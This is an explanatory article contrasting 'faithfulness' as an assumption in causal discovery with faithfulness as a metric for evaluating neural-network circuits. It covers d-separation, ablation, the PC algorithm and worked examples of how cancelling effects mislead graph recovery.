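# Faithfulness in Causal Discovery and Faithfulness in Circuit Evaluation

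## Causal graphs, computation graphs and circuits

"Faithfulness" means different things in causal discovery and mechanistic interpretability. In causal discovery, a branch of statistics and machine learning, researchers try to learn cause-and-effect structure from data. Causal faithfulness is the assumption that a probability distribution has no conditional independences beyond those its causal graph implies. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. Circuit faithfulness is a score for how closely one part of a network reproduces the whole network's output when researchers disable the rest.

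Someone who reads both literatures could easily confuse their two senses of "faithfulness", because both fields draw directed graphs, reason about interventions and share notation. For example, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, write the disabling of network parts with the "do" operator of causal inference. Faithfulness can also mean, more loosely, how accurately an explanation represents the reasoning that produced a model's behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work that grounds interpretability in causal models, uses this looser meaning and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree. A causal-discovery researcher would not expect this sense of the word in work on structural causal models.

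Reporting habits add to the confusion. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, audited ten interpretability papers and judged that five used a metric such as faithfulness or completeness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind the claim. One person coded the small, hand-picked sample, so the count doesn't show how common the habit is.

### Causal graphs and structural causal models

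In a causal graph, the nodes are variables, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. The graph is usually a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows straight into it, and its descendants are the variables that can be reached from it by following the arrows. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the graph includes, so adding an intermediate variable may make a direct cause indirect.

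The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, the gas level and the flame range from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat ranges from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other variables are 0 or 1. The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right side of an equation to the variable on the left. It contains less information than the equations. For example, it shows that the flame depends on the gas level and the igniter, but not that the two are multiplied.

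A structural causal model is a causal graph together with equations of this sort. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald, 2026) gives the general form: each variable X<sub>j</sub> equals f<sub>j</sub>(parents of X<sub>j</sub>, N<sub>j</sub>), where N<sub>j</sub> is a noise term independent of all the other noise terms. The grill's three equations have no noise terms, so any randomness comes from the four variables that no equation determines, which are the gas connection, the knob, the igniter and whether the meat is on.

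An intervention sets a variable from outside and overrides its usual causes. Suppose the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, someone has pressed the igniter and the meat is on. The flame is then 3 and the meat comes out well done. To intervene on the flame, we replace its equation with Flame = 1 and leave the other equations alone. The meat now comes out rare, but the gas level stays at 3 because the effects of an intervention travel only forward along the arrows. A cook who presses the igniter and sees a low flame can infer from this observation that the gas level is low, but learns nothing about the gas by producing a low flame some other way (with kerosene and a match, in the Encyclopedia's example).

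### Conditional independence and d-separation

Two variables A and B are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities for the other. They are conditionally independent given a third variable C when this holds for someone who already knows C, that is, when P(A | B, C) = P(A | C). The arrows of a causal graph affect which independences appear in the data, and three small arrangements of arrows are enough to explain how. Suppose people use the grill on many evenings, and the connection, knob, igniter and meat vary independently of each other.

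In a chain such as Gas knob → Gas level → Flame, the two ends are related, so higher knob settings go with higher flames. But once the gas level is known, also knowing the knob setting doesn't help predict the flame, because the knob affects the flame only through the gas.

A fork has a common cause in the middle. If the flame also heats the lid, the graph contains Lid temperature ← Flame → Meat cooked. Lid temperature and how well the meat is cooked are correlated although neither affects the other, and the correlation disappears among evenings with the same flame.

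A collider, such as Gas connected → Gas level ← Gas knob, behaves the opposite way. The connection and the knob start out unrelated. But once the cook knows that no gas is flowing, they can infer from seeing the knob on high that the supply is disconnected. Knowing a common effect makes its causes informative about each other, which statisticians call "explaining away". Knowing an effect further downstream does the same, but more weakly. If there is no flame and the knob is on high, a disconnected supply becomes more likely, though the igniter may also be at fault.

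The rule of d-separation extends this to graphs of any size. The "d" stands for "directional", according to *d-Separation Without Tears* (2000), a tutorial on a UCLA blog about causal analysis. A path is any sequence of arrows that links two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set Z of known variables blocks a path if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in Z;
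- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z.

Two variables are d-separated given Z when Z blocks every path between them. In the grill, the only path between the knob and the igniter is Gas knob → Gas level → Flame ← Igniter. When Z is empty, the collider at Flame blocks this path. Adding Flame to Z opens it. Adding Gas level as well closes it again, because Gas level is the middle of a chain. Checking this requires only the graph, not equations or data.

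The Markov condition requires every d-separation in the graph to appear as an independence in the distribution. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) states the condition as each variable being independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. A structural causal model with independent noise terms always satisfies the condition, as *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) notes. The condition can fail when the graph omits a common cause. For example, a graph with only the lid and the meat in it, and no arrow between them, would wrongly imply that the two are independent.

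Causal faithfulness is the converse, from independence in the data back to d-separation in the graph, and independent noise does not guarantee it.

### A network as a structural causal model

A neural network is a set of equations in which later values depend on earlier ones. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) writes a small network as H<sub>1</sub> = f<sub>1</sub>(X), H<sub>2</sub> = f<sub>2</sub>(H<sub>1</sub>), Y = f<sub>3</sub>(H<sub>2</sub>), where X is the input, H<sub>1</sub> and H<sub>2</sub> are internal values, or activations, and Y is the output. Running the network on an input means solving these equations in order. Adding a probability distribution over inputs gives a structural causal model. Its causal graph is the network's computation graph, which shows which components feed into which.

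*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this framing as standard in mechanistic interpretability, and treats the input distribution as the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. Running the same network on arithmetic prompts and on factual questions therefore gives two different structural causal models that share one computation graph. Unlike in the general form above, all the randomness in both models comes from the input, so fixing the input fixes every activation.

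The computation graph is known, but researchers can draw it in different ways. Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. These layers contain attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. The nodes of the graph can be whole layers, heads and MLP layers, or single neurons. Miller and colleagues report that circuit researchers most often use heads and MLP layers.

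Researchers also choose how to draw the connections. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a shared running total, so a researcher can draw an arrow from every component to every later one, or separate each complete route from input to output. The number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers. These graphs all represent the same function, but they allow different interventions. Replacing a node's activation changes what every later component receives, whereas replacing the value on a single edge changes what one component receives.

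### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a subgraph of the computation graph that researchers propose as the part that carries out a particular task. According to Miller and colleagues, the most studied language-model circuit is in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Its task is to continue sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", where the correct next word is "Mary". The complement of a circuit is the rest of the computation graph.

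To test a circuit, researchers commonly run the network while overwriting the activations in the complement. This overwriting is ablation. Miller and colleagues write the result as

F(x) = M(x | do(a = ã)), for every activation a outside C,

where M is the full network, x the input, C the circuit and ã the replacement value. It is the same operation as striking out the equation for the flame and writing in a number. The main kinds of ablation differ in where the number comes from:

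- **Zero ablation** replaces the activation with zero. Zero is an arbitrary choice, and it can push the network into states far from those it reaches in ordinary use.
- **Mean ablation** uses the component's average activation over some set of inputs.
- **Resample ablation** uses the activation that the component has on a different input. This is often a "corrupted" prompt, which keeps the form of the original and changes the details that matter. For the sentence about Mary, a corrupted version has three different names, so that no name occurs twice.

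Some researchers instead add random noise to the network's input and use the activations from that run as replacements, which can also push the network far from its normal states. Mean and resample ablation keep it closer to those states. They also remove less information, since they erase only what varies from prompt to prompt and keep what is constant, such as general grammar.

A toy network illustrates the difference. Its input X is 0 or 1 equally often, unit A computes 3X, unit B is always 1, and the output is A + B.

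| What runs | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | 1 | 4 |
| Circuit {A}, with B at zero | 0 | 3 |
| Circuit {A}, with B at its mean or resampled | 1 | 4 |
| Circuit {B}, with A at zero | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {B}, with A at its mean | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Circuit {B}, with A resampled from the other input | 4 | 1 |

Circuit {A} reproduces the full network exactly under mean or resample ablation but is off by 1 under zero ablation. Both results are correct, because zero ablation tests whether A accounts for the whole output, while the other two test only whether it accounts for how the output changes with the input. The last two rows differ for a similar reason, because averaging A removes all information about the input from it, whereas resampling A gives it a value from a different input.

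### Identification

Evidence identifies an answer when, together with the stated assumptions, it leaves only that answer or one stated class of equivalent answers. Suppose two numbers are unknown and we observe only that their sum is 10. The pair 3 and 7 fits exactly, but so do 4 and 6 and infinitely many other pairs. Measuring the sum more precisely would not help, because identifying the numbers requires a different kind of evidence.

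A second observation, that the first number minus the second is 4, would show that the first is 7 and the second is 3. Assuming that the two numbers are equal would also give a single answer, 5 and 5, but that answer is only as reliable as the assumption. If the second observation were instead that the product is 21, the numbers would have to be 3 and 7, but we couldn't tell which comes first. The evidence would then identify the pair only up to swapping.

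In statistics, a model's parameters are its unknown quantities. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the usual definition of identifiability, which is that different parameter values always produce different distributions of the observable data. If we observe only the sum of two unknown numbers, the model is not identifiable, since 3 and 7 produce the same observation as 4 and 6.

### Two starting points

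Causal discovery begins with data and no graph. Even three variables allow 25 DAGs. Each of the three pairs can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow, which makes 27 combinations, and two of those are cycles. Independences in the data can rule out some of the 25 but may leave more than one. For example, the chain A → C → B and the fork A ← C → B imply the same independence. To infer a graph from data, researchers must make assumptions about how the data arose, and Kugler and colleagues stress that such assumptions are often untestable. Causal faithfulness is among the most common of them.

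Circuit research begins with the whole graph, so researchers do not have to infer from data whether a given attention head feeds a given MLP layer. With access to a network's weights, they can also record any activation and set it to any value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* counts this access as an advantage that interpretability has over other sciences. But researchers do not know which part of the graph the network relies on for a given task, and even a graph with only 20 edges has more than a million possible subsets of edges.

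## Faithfulness as an assumption in causal discovery

Causal faithfulness allows researchers to infer from an independence in the data that the causal graph contains a matching d-separation. A distribution P is faithful to a DAG G if, for all disjoint sets of variables A, B and C:

A and B are independent given C in P ⇒ A and B are d-separated given C in G.

When the Markov condition, the converse of faithfulness, also holds, the independences in the data exactly match the d-separations in the graph. Causal faithfulness is often easier to apply in an equivalent form: if C leaves any path between A and B open, then A and B must be dependent given C. In particular, two variables joined by an arrow must be dependent given any set of other variables, because no such set can block the arrow.

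The assumption has had several names. *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks* (Meek, 2013), which first appeared in 1995, attributes them to three works. Judea Pearl's 1988 book called the graph a "perfect map" of the distribution, Pearl and Thomas Verma called such distributions "stable" in 1991, and Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines used "faithful" in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. "Stable" is a useful description because an independence that follows from d-separation survives any change in the strengths of the causal effects, whereas one that violates causal faithfulness usually disappears when those strengths change slightly.

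### What the assumption identifies

Causal sufficiency is the assumption that the data include every common cause of any two measured variables. Together with the Markov condition and causal faithfulness, it makes the Markov equivalence class of the true graph identifiable. This class is the set of all DAGs that imply the same conditional independences as the true graph. Two DAGs belong to the same class when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among triples whose two outer variables are not linked.

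With three variables, the 25 possible DAGs fall into 11 classes:

| Linked pairs | DAGs | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| One | 6 | 3, with two DAGs each |
| Two | 12 | 3 with a single collider DAG each, and 3 with three DAGs each |
| Three | 6 | 1 |

Each class with three DAGs contains a fork and two chains that run in opposite directions. The collider A → C ← B is alone in its class, so the data would identify all of its arrows. The six DAGs that link all three pairs imply no independences. If the true graph is one of these six, the absence of independences in the data shows that every pair is linked but doesn't show the direction of any arrow.

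### A cancellation that misleads the PC algorithm

Consider three variables with independent Gaussian noise terms N<sub>1</sub>, N<sub>2</sub> and N<sub>3</sub>, each with mean 0 and variance 1:

- X<sub>1</sub> = N<sub>1</sub>
- X<sub>2</sub> = 2·X<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub>
- X<sub>3</sub> = 3·X<sub>2</sub> − 6·X<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>3</sub>

The graph has the arrows X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> → X<sub>3</sub> and X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>3</sub>. Raising X<sub>1</sub> by one unit lowers X<sub>3</sub> by 6 directly and raises it by 2·3 = 6 through X<sub>2</sub>, so the two effects cancel. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives X<sub>3</sub> = 3·N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub>, which does not contain N<sub>1</sub>. X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are therefore independent even though an arrow joins them, so the distribution is not faithful to its graph.

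For Gaussian variables, independence is the same as zero correlation. Conditional independence is the same as zero partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after subtracting from both variables what the conditioning variables predict. The model has these values:

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | 0.89 | 0.99 |
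| X<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>3</sub> | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>3</sub> | 0 | −0.94 |

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is a standard method for recovering a graph from independence tests. Suppose it has unlimited data, so that every test gives the right answer. It proceeds as follows:

1. PC begins with an undirected line between every pair of variables.
2. It tests each pair without conditioning on anything. X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> turn out to be independent, so PC deletes the line between them and records that the empty set separates them.
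3. It tests the remaining pairs given one neighbouring variable. X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are dependent given X<sub>3</sub>, and X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are dependent given X<sub>1</sub>, so both lines stay.
4. It looks for triples whose outer variables are not linked, and finds X<sub>1</sub> – X<sub>2</sub> – X<sub>3</sub>. If X<sub>2</sub> were the middle of a chain or a fork, only a set containing X<sub>2</sub> could separate X<sub>1</sub> from X<sub>3</sub>. The recorded set is empty, so PC concludes that X<sub>2</sub> is a collider.
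5. It returns X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub> ← X<sub>3</sub>.

This graph lacks the arrow from X<sub>1</sub> to X<sub>3</sub> and reverses the arrow from X<sub>2</sub> to X<sub>3</sub>. An analyst who trusted it would expect an intervention on X<sub>2</sub> to leave X<sub>3</sub> unchanged, but in the true model, raising X<sub>2</sub> by one unit raises X<sub>3</sub> by three.

PC's wrong answer is also more specific than the right one would have been. If the direct effect were −5 instead of −6, the distribution would be faithful to its graph, and PC would keep all three lines and orient none of them. With −6, PC orients every line it keeps, so nothing in the output suggests a problem.

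Further independence tests would not help, because the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph. The only d-separation in the returned graph is between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> given the empty set, which matches the only independence in the data. The strong partial correlation between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> given X<sub>2</sub>, which PC never checks, is also consistent with that graph, because X<sub>2</sub> is a collider in it and conditioning on a collider makes its causes dependent.

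No analysis of these observations could reveal the error, because a second model, whose graph is the one that PC returned, produces the same joint distribution as the true model. In this second model, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are independent Gaussian variables with variances 1 and 10, and X<sub>2</sub> = 2·X<sub>1</sub> + 0.3·X<sub>3</sub> + M, where M is independent Gaussian noise with variance 0.1.

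Researchers could avoid this mistake if they knew the order of the variables. *Geometry of the Faithfulness Assumption in Causal Inference* (Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues, 2013) makes this point about the same three-variable graph with general coefficients. If X<sub>1</sub> comes first and X<sub>3</sub> last, the arrow between them exists exactly when they are dependent given X<sub>2</sub>. With a single test, researchers would find the partial correlation of −0.94 and keep the arrow.

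### Which violations tests can detect

Some other violations do leave evidence in the data. In *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, Joseph Ramsey, Jiji Zhang and Peter Spirtes separate two consequences of causal faithfulness that PC uses at different steps:

- **Adjacency-faithfulness** requires two variables with an arrow between them to be dependent given every set of other variables. PC relies on this when it deletes a line.
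- **Orientation-faithfulness** applies to triples X – Y – Z in which X and Z are not linked. If Y is a collider, X and Z must be dependent given every set that contains Y. If Y is not a collider, they must be dependent given every set that leaves Y out. PC relies on this when it orients arrows.

The 2·3 − 6 model violates adjacency-faithfulness. It cannot violate orientation-faithfulness, which applies only to triples with exactly one unlinked pair, because its true graph links all three pairs.

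When adjacency-faithfulness holds, researchers can test for failures of orientation-faithfulness without knowing the true graph. Suppose a switch A selects red or green for a lamp, B is the state of the lamp (off, red or green), and C records whether a light meter detects any light. A loose wire keeps the lamp off half the time, whatever the switch setting. The switch affects the lamp, which affects the meter, but the switch setting does not change the chance that the meter detects light, so A and C are independent, both unconditionally and given B.

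PC finds the unconditional independence first, so it orients the edges as A → B ← C. Under faithfulness, that graph implies that A and C are dependent given B, but they are independent. A chain or a fork would also violate faithfulness, because either would imply that A and C are dependent when B is unknown. An extra test of A and C given B is therefore enough to show that no DAG is faithful to this distribution.

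Ramsey, Zhang and Spirtes built this check into a modified algorithm, Conservative PC. Before orienting a triple, it looks for every separating set among the neighbours of the two outer variables. If the middle variable appears in some but not all of these sets, the algorithm marks the triple as ambiguous instead of orienting it. Given perfect tests, the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness, its output always represents the true graph. In simulations with realistic sample sizes, it also drew significantly fewer false arrowheads than PC, even when causal faithfulness held. This is probably because very weak arrows come close to violating orientation-faithfulness, so ordinary sampling error can lead PC to orient triples wrongly.

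Conservative PC still fails on the 2·3 − 6 model. It deletes the line between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub>, as PC does, then finds that the empty set separates them and that {X<sub>2</sub>} does not. Both results indicate that X<sub>2</sub> is a collider, so the algorithm finds no ambiguity and returns the same wrong graph.

Some failures of adjacency-faithfulness are easier to detect. If X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are fair coin flips and X<sub>3</sub> records whether they differ, every pair is independent and PC deletes all three lines. But any two of the variables determine the third, so testing whether X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent given X<sub>3</sub> would reveal a dependence that contradicts the empty graph. A violation is undetectable when some wrong graph fits the independences perfectly. Data alone cannot rule this out, so researchers who know nothing about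 the graph cannot test causal faithfulness as a whole.

### The argument that violations are rare

The usual defence of the assumption is that violations require an improbable coincidence. With general coefficients, the three-variable model is X<sub>2</sub> = a·X<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> = b·X<sub>2</sub> + c·X<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>3</sub>. The covariance of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> is then c + ab, so the two are independent only when c = −ab. This equation describes a surface in the three-dimensional space of possible values for a, b and c. A surface has no volume, so coefficients drawn at random from any smooth distribution satisfy the equation with probability zero.

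Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved this for linear Gaussian models on any DAG, and Meek extended it to discrete variables with finitely many values. In the proof, if the graph does not imply an independence, that independence holds only where the parameters solve some polynomial equation. Some parameter values always fail to solve the equation, so its solutions have measure zero, meaning they have no volume. A finite graph gives only finitely many such equations, and a finite union of sets of measure zero also has measure zero.

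*Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (Boeken, Forré and Mooij, 2024) extends the defence beyond these two families. With no restriction on the type of distribution, there is no standard notion of volume, so the paper uses closeness instead. It measures closeness by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The paper proves that among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given DAG, the faithful ones form a dense set, meaning that there are faithful distributions arbitrarily close to any unfaithful one. In the example, changing −6 to −6.001 is enough to make the distribution faithful. The set is also open, meaning that a small enough change to a faithful distribution never makes it unfaithful.

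These theorems leave open whether coefficients in nature follow a smooth distribution. Boeken and colleagues themselves give a realistic example of cancellation, in which opening a window lets in cold air but also causes a thermostat to turn up the heating, so the room temperature stays the same. This has the structure of the 2·3 − 6 model, with the window as X<sub>1</sub>, the heating as X<sub>2</sub> and the temperature as X<sub>3</sub>. The effects cancel because someone designed the thermostat to do this. Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026), in *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, make the same argument about living cells, where evolution has produced pathways that compensate for each other. They therefore consider cancellation very likely in practice, even though it may be unlikely in a randomly generated model. A similar doubt applies to trained neural networks,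 whose weights come from optimisation.

Exact relationships between variables violate faithfulness even when no effects cancel out. In the gas grill example, the flame heats both the lid and the meat. If a gauge displays the size of the flame exactly, then once the gauge reading is known, the lid temperature gives no further information about the meat. The lid and the meat are therefore independent given the gauge, but they are not d-separated, because the path Lid temperature ← Flame → Meat cooked is open when the flame itself is not in the conditioning set. Data sets that record the same quantity twice, or include a total along with its parts, can have this problem whatever the strengths of the effects.

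The measure-zero argument depends on whether the parameters can reasonably be treated as random. The argument is reasonable for a system whose effects have unrelated origins, but weak for one that someone designed, or evolution selected, to hold a quantity steady.

### Near-violations and finite samples

Even where exact violations are rare, a model can be so close to one that the difference would not be detectable in any realistic data set. Meek made this point when he proved his theorem, and suggested that near-violations are the interesting problem when learning from data. The last column below shows how quickly the problem grows in the example. It gives the approximate number of observations needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub>, using a standard test at the 5% significance level.

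| Direct effect of X<sub>1</sub> on X<sub>3</sub> | Correlation of X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> | Observations needed |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.30 | 84 |
| −5.9 | 0.032 | 7,900 |
| −5.99 | 0.0032 | 785,000 |
| −6 | 0 | No number is enough |

If the direct effect is −5.99, causal faithfulness holds and the theorems apply. But with 1,000 observations, PC would return the wrong graph about 95% of the time, because the test would almost always fail to detect the correlation.

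A method is pointwise consistent if, for each fixed model, its probability of error goes to zero as the data grow. The amount of data needed may depend on the model, which the researcher is trying to find. A method is uniformly consistent if a single sample size keeps the probability of error low for all the models under consideration. PC is pointwise consistent under the Markov condition and causal faithfulness. Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman proved that uniform consistency is impossible under these assumptions when the order of the variables is unknown, because there are always faithful models arbitrarily close to a model with a different causal effect.

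Pointwise consistency is also easy to obtain. Kugler and colleagues observe that researchers can make any graph-proposing procedure pointwise consistent, even a useless one, by also running an established consistent algorithm and keeping whichever graph scores better.

Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, which first appeared in 2003, proposed a stronger assumption that restores uniform consistency. A Gaussian distribution is λ-strong-faithful to a DAG if, for every pair of variables and every set C of other variables:

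the pair is not d-separated given C ⇔ the absolute partial correlation of the pair given C is greater than λ.

Here λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary causal faithfulness. The assumption rules out models that are close to violating faithfulness. For example, the model with −5.99 fails it for any λ above about 0.0032. Under λ-strong-faithfulness, algorithms such as PC are uniformly consistent without modification.

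However, λ-strong-faithfulness also rules out weak arrows, which may well exist. Zhang and Spirtes therefore propose a milder assumption, the k-Constraint, under which every partial correlation between two variables must be at least k times the direct effect between them. A small correlation then implies a small direct effect. They suggest that social scientists implicitly assume something like this when they drop statistically insignificant variables from a regression and interpret the remaining coefficients causally. The k-Constraint supports uniform consistency only for algorithms that sometimes return "no conclusion".

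### How common near-violations are

The set of models that violate λ-strong-faithfulness has positive measure because it includes a layer around each surface of exact violations. Uhler and colleagues calculated how much space these layers take up for linear models with noise of variance 1 and coefficients drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. The three-variable graph has six surfaces. Three are flat, and each corresponds to a missing arrow. The other three, including c = −ab, curve through the cube of possible coefficients. Larger and denser graphs have more surfaces with more curvature, so the layers fill more of the space.

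For three families of graphs with p variables, they proved that the share of models that violate λ-strong-faithfulness is at least 1 − (1 − λ)<sup>m</sup>, where m depends on the family. The last column gives this bound for ten variables and λ = 0.01, which is about the sampling error of a correlation estimated from 10,000 observations.

| Graph | m | m for ten variables | Minimum share in violation |
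|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with all arrows pointing away from the root | p − 1 | 9 | 9% |
| Single loop, ignoring arrow directions | p + (p − 1)(p − 2)/2 | 46 | 37% |
| One variable affecting another through p − 2 parallel intermediaries | (p − 2)(2<sup>p−3</sup> + 1) | 1,032 | Over 99.9% |

In a tree, only one path connects any two variables, so effects cannot cancel, and the 9% comes entirely from individual arrows that are too weak. In graphs with loops, effects can also cancel. With parallel intermediaries, each added variable roughly doubles the number of possible conditioning sets, and effects could nearly cancel in any of them.

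PC does not run every possible test, so it needs somewhat less than full λ-strong-faithfulness. For the ten-variable loop, the minimum share of models that violate the required condition falls from 37% to 25% for PC, and to 17% for Conservative PC, which needs only the adjacency part. The bounds do not change for trees and parallel intermediaries. In simulations by Uhler and colleagues on random graphs, violations were also common, even with ten variables, an average of two neighbours per variable and λ = 0.01, and adding loops made them considerably more common.

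These results cover linear models and methods that test correlations. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) looked for the same problem in nonlinear data and in neural causal discovery, where neural networks learn the equations while an optimiser searches for the graph. They generated data from random graphs whose equations were small, randomly initialised neural networks, and measured dependence with rank correlations, which do not require a linear relationship. In graphs with six variables and an average of one neighbour per variable, about half of the distributions were strong-faithful at λ = 0.03, and about 20% at λ = 0.1. The proportion fell as graphs became larger or denser.

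They then built an idealised discovery method to separate the effect of limited data from other sources of error. For graphs with five variables, it trained a separate network for each variable with each possible set of parents and scored every DAG, so a poor search could not cause errors. It recovered the right equivalence class for only 34 of 90 data sets with 2,500 observations, and for 35 with 8,000. Data sets that needed 8,000 observations all had an estimated λ below 0.05, whereas those that needed only 20 averaged around 0.2.

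Four published neural methods did poorly as well. On ten-variable graphs, their F1 scores, which combine the share of predicted edges that are correct with the share of true edges found, ranged from 0.52 to 0.61 out of 1. Across 90 distributions, a higher estimated λ went with fewer errors (a rank correlation of −0.46). This moderate association does not prove that near-violations cause the errors, because distributions with a high λ also tend to have stronger effects, which are easier to find for other reasons.

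The apparent frequency of near-violations also depends on how researchers generate test data. Kugler and colleagues describe a recent benchmark design that standardises the variance of every variable so that algorithms cannot exploit differences in variance. Standardising also confines the coefficients to a smaller region closer to exact violations. Uniform coefficients and randomly initialised networks are also choices about how to generate data, and real systems may be easier or harder than either.

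### Covariance-faithfulness

Causal faithfulness is not the only assumption under which the data identify a Markov equivalence class. Kugler and colleagues compare it with covariance-faithfulness, which replaces independence with zero partial correlation. A distribution is covariance-faithful to a DAG if, for every pair of variables and every set S of other variables:

the partial correlation of the pair given S is zero ⇔ the pair is d-separated given S.

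For Gaussian variables, the two assumptions are equivalent, so the 2·3 − 6 model violates both. Two models whose graphs link all three variables show that neither assumption implies the other outside the Gaussian case.

A distribution can be faithful without being covariance-faithful. One example is the model X<sub>1</sub> = N<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> = X<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> = 2·X<sub>1</sub> − X<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub>, with non-Gaussian noise terms of equal variance. Substitution gives X<sub>2</sub> = N<sub>1</sub> + N<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> = N<sub>1</sub> − N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub>. The contributions of N<sub>1</sub> and N<sub>2</sub> to the covariance of X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> cancel, so X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are uncorrelated despite the arrow between them. They are still dependent, because by the Darmois–Skitovich theorem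 two sums of independent noise terms can be independent only if every term they share is Gaussian.

In the other model, X<sub>1</sub> takes the value 0, 1 or 2 and affects both of the other variables. X<sub>2</sub> affects X<sub>3</sub> only by determining whether to flip the sign of N<sub>3</sub>, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Flipping the sign does not change the distribution of N<sub>3</sub>, so X<sub>2</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> are independent given X<sub>1</sub>. Their partial correlation given X<sub>1</sub> is still about −0.13, because the relationships are not linear and subtracting a linear prediction does not remove all the influence of X<sub>1</sub>. This distribution is covariance-faithful but not faithful.

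Kugler and colleagues conclude that researchers prefer causal faithfulness to covariance-faithfulness by convention. The classical measure-zero theorem for linear Gaussian models supports both assumptions equally, and neither is testable. Covariance-faithfulness also has a practical advantage, because it lets researchers run algorithms designed for linear Gaussian data on other data without assuming anything about the form of the equations.

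The comparison is uneven, partly because the theorems for discrete variables and for unrestricted distributions are about causal faithfulness. Covariance-faithfulness also requires more, since every d-separation must appear as a zero partial correlation. The Markov condition guarantees the corresponding independence but, in nonlinear models, not the zero partial correlation. Kugler and colleagues acknowledge that covariance-faithfulness can often fail. Their examples still show that causal faithfulness is one possible assumption among several, and that choosing a different one can change the graph an algorithm returns.

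Other assumptions let methods use information beyond independences between the variables. Suppose the noise terms in the 2·3 − 6 model were uniform instead of Gaussian. X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> would still be independent, and PC would still return X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub> ← X<sub>3</sub>. But if that graph were correct and the equations linear, the part of X<sub>2</sub> that X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>3</sub> do not predict would be independent of both. This part is 0.1·N<sub>2</sub> − 0.3·N<sub>3</sub>, which is uncorrelated with X<sub>3</sub> = 3·N<sub>2</sub> + N<sub>3</sub> but, by the same theorem, not independent of it. Testing for this dependence would reveal the error. Methods that assume linear equations and non-Gaussian noise use this kind of evidence to identify the whole DAG.

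### Discovery from interventions alone

Interventions can reveal the cancelled arrow even in the Gaussian case, if researchers intervene on more than one variable at a time. Changing X<sub>1</sub> alone leaves X<sub>3</sub> as it was, because the two effects still cancel. But if researchers hold X<sub>2</sub> fixed while changing X<sub>1</sub>, only the direct effect remains, and X<sub>3</sub> falls by 6 for each unit increase in X<sub>1</sub>.

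Mazaheri and colleagues turn this into a general method with a weaker assumption, intervention-immediacy faithfulness. It applies only when the arrow from A to B is the sole directed path from A to B, either from the start or after the experimenter has fixed other variables and so removed the paths through them. In that case, intervening on A must change the distribution of B. Effects can still cancel under this assumption, because cancellation needs at least two paths.

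On the 2·3 − 6 model, the method works as follows:

1. It intervenes on each variable separately. Changing X<sub>1</sub> affects X<sub>2</sub>, changing X<sub>2</sub> affects X<sub>3</sub>, and changing X<sub>3</sub> affects nothing. This gives X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>2</sub> → X<sub>3</sub>.
2. It adds an arrow wherever a directed path exists, which gives X<sub>1</sub> → X<sub>3</sub> as a candidate.
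3. It tests each arrow by fixing the other possible parents of the variable it points to. With X<sub>2</sub> fixed, changing X<sub>1</sub> still changes X<sub>3</sub>, so the candidate stays. The other two arrows pass their tests as well, and the method returns the true graph.

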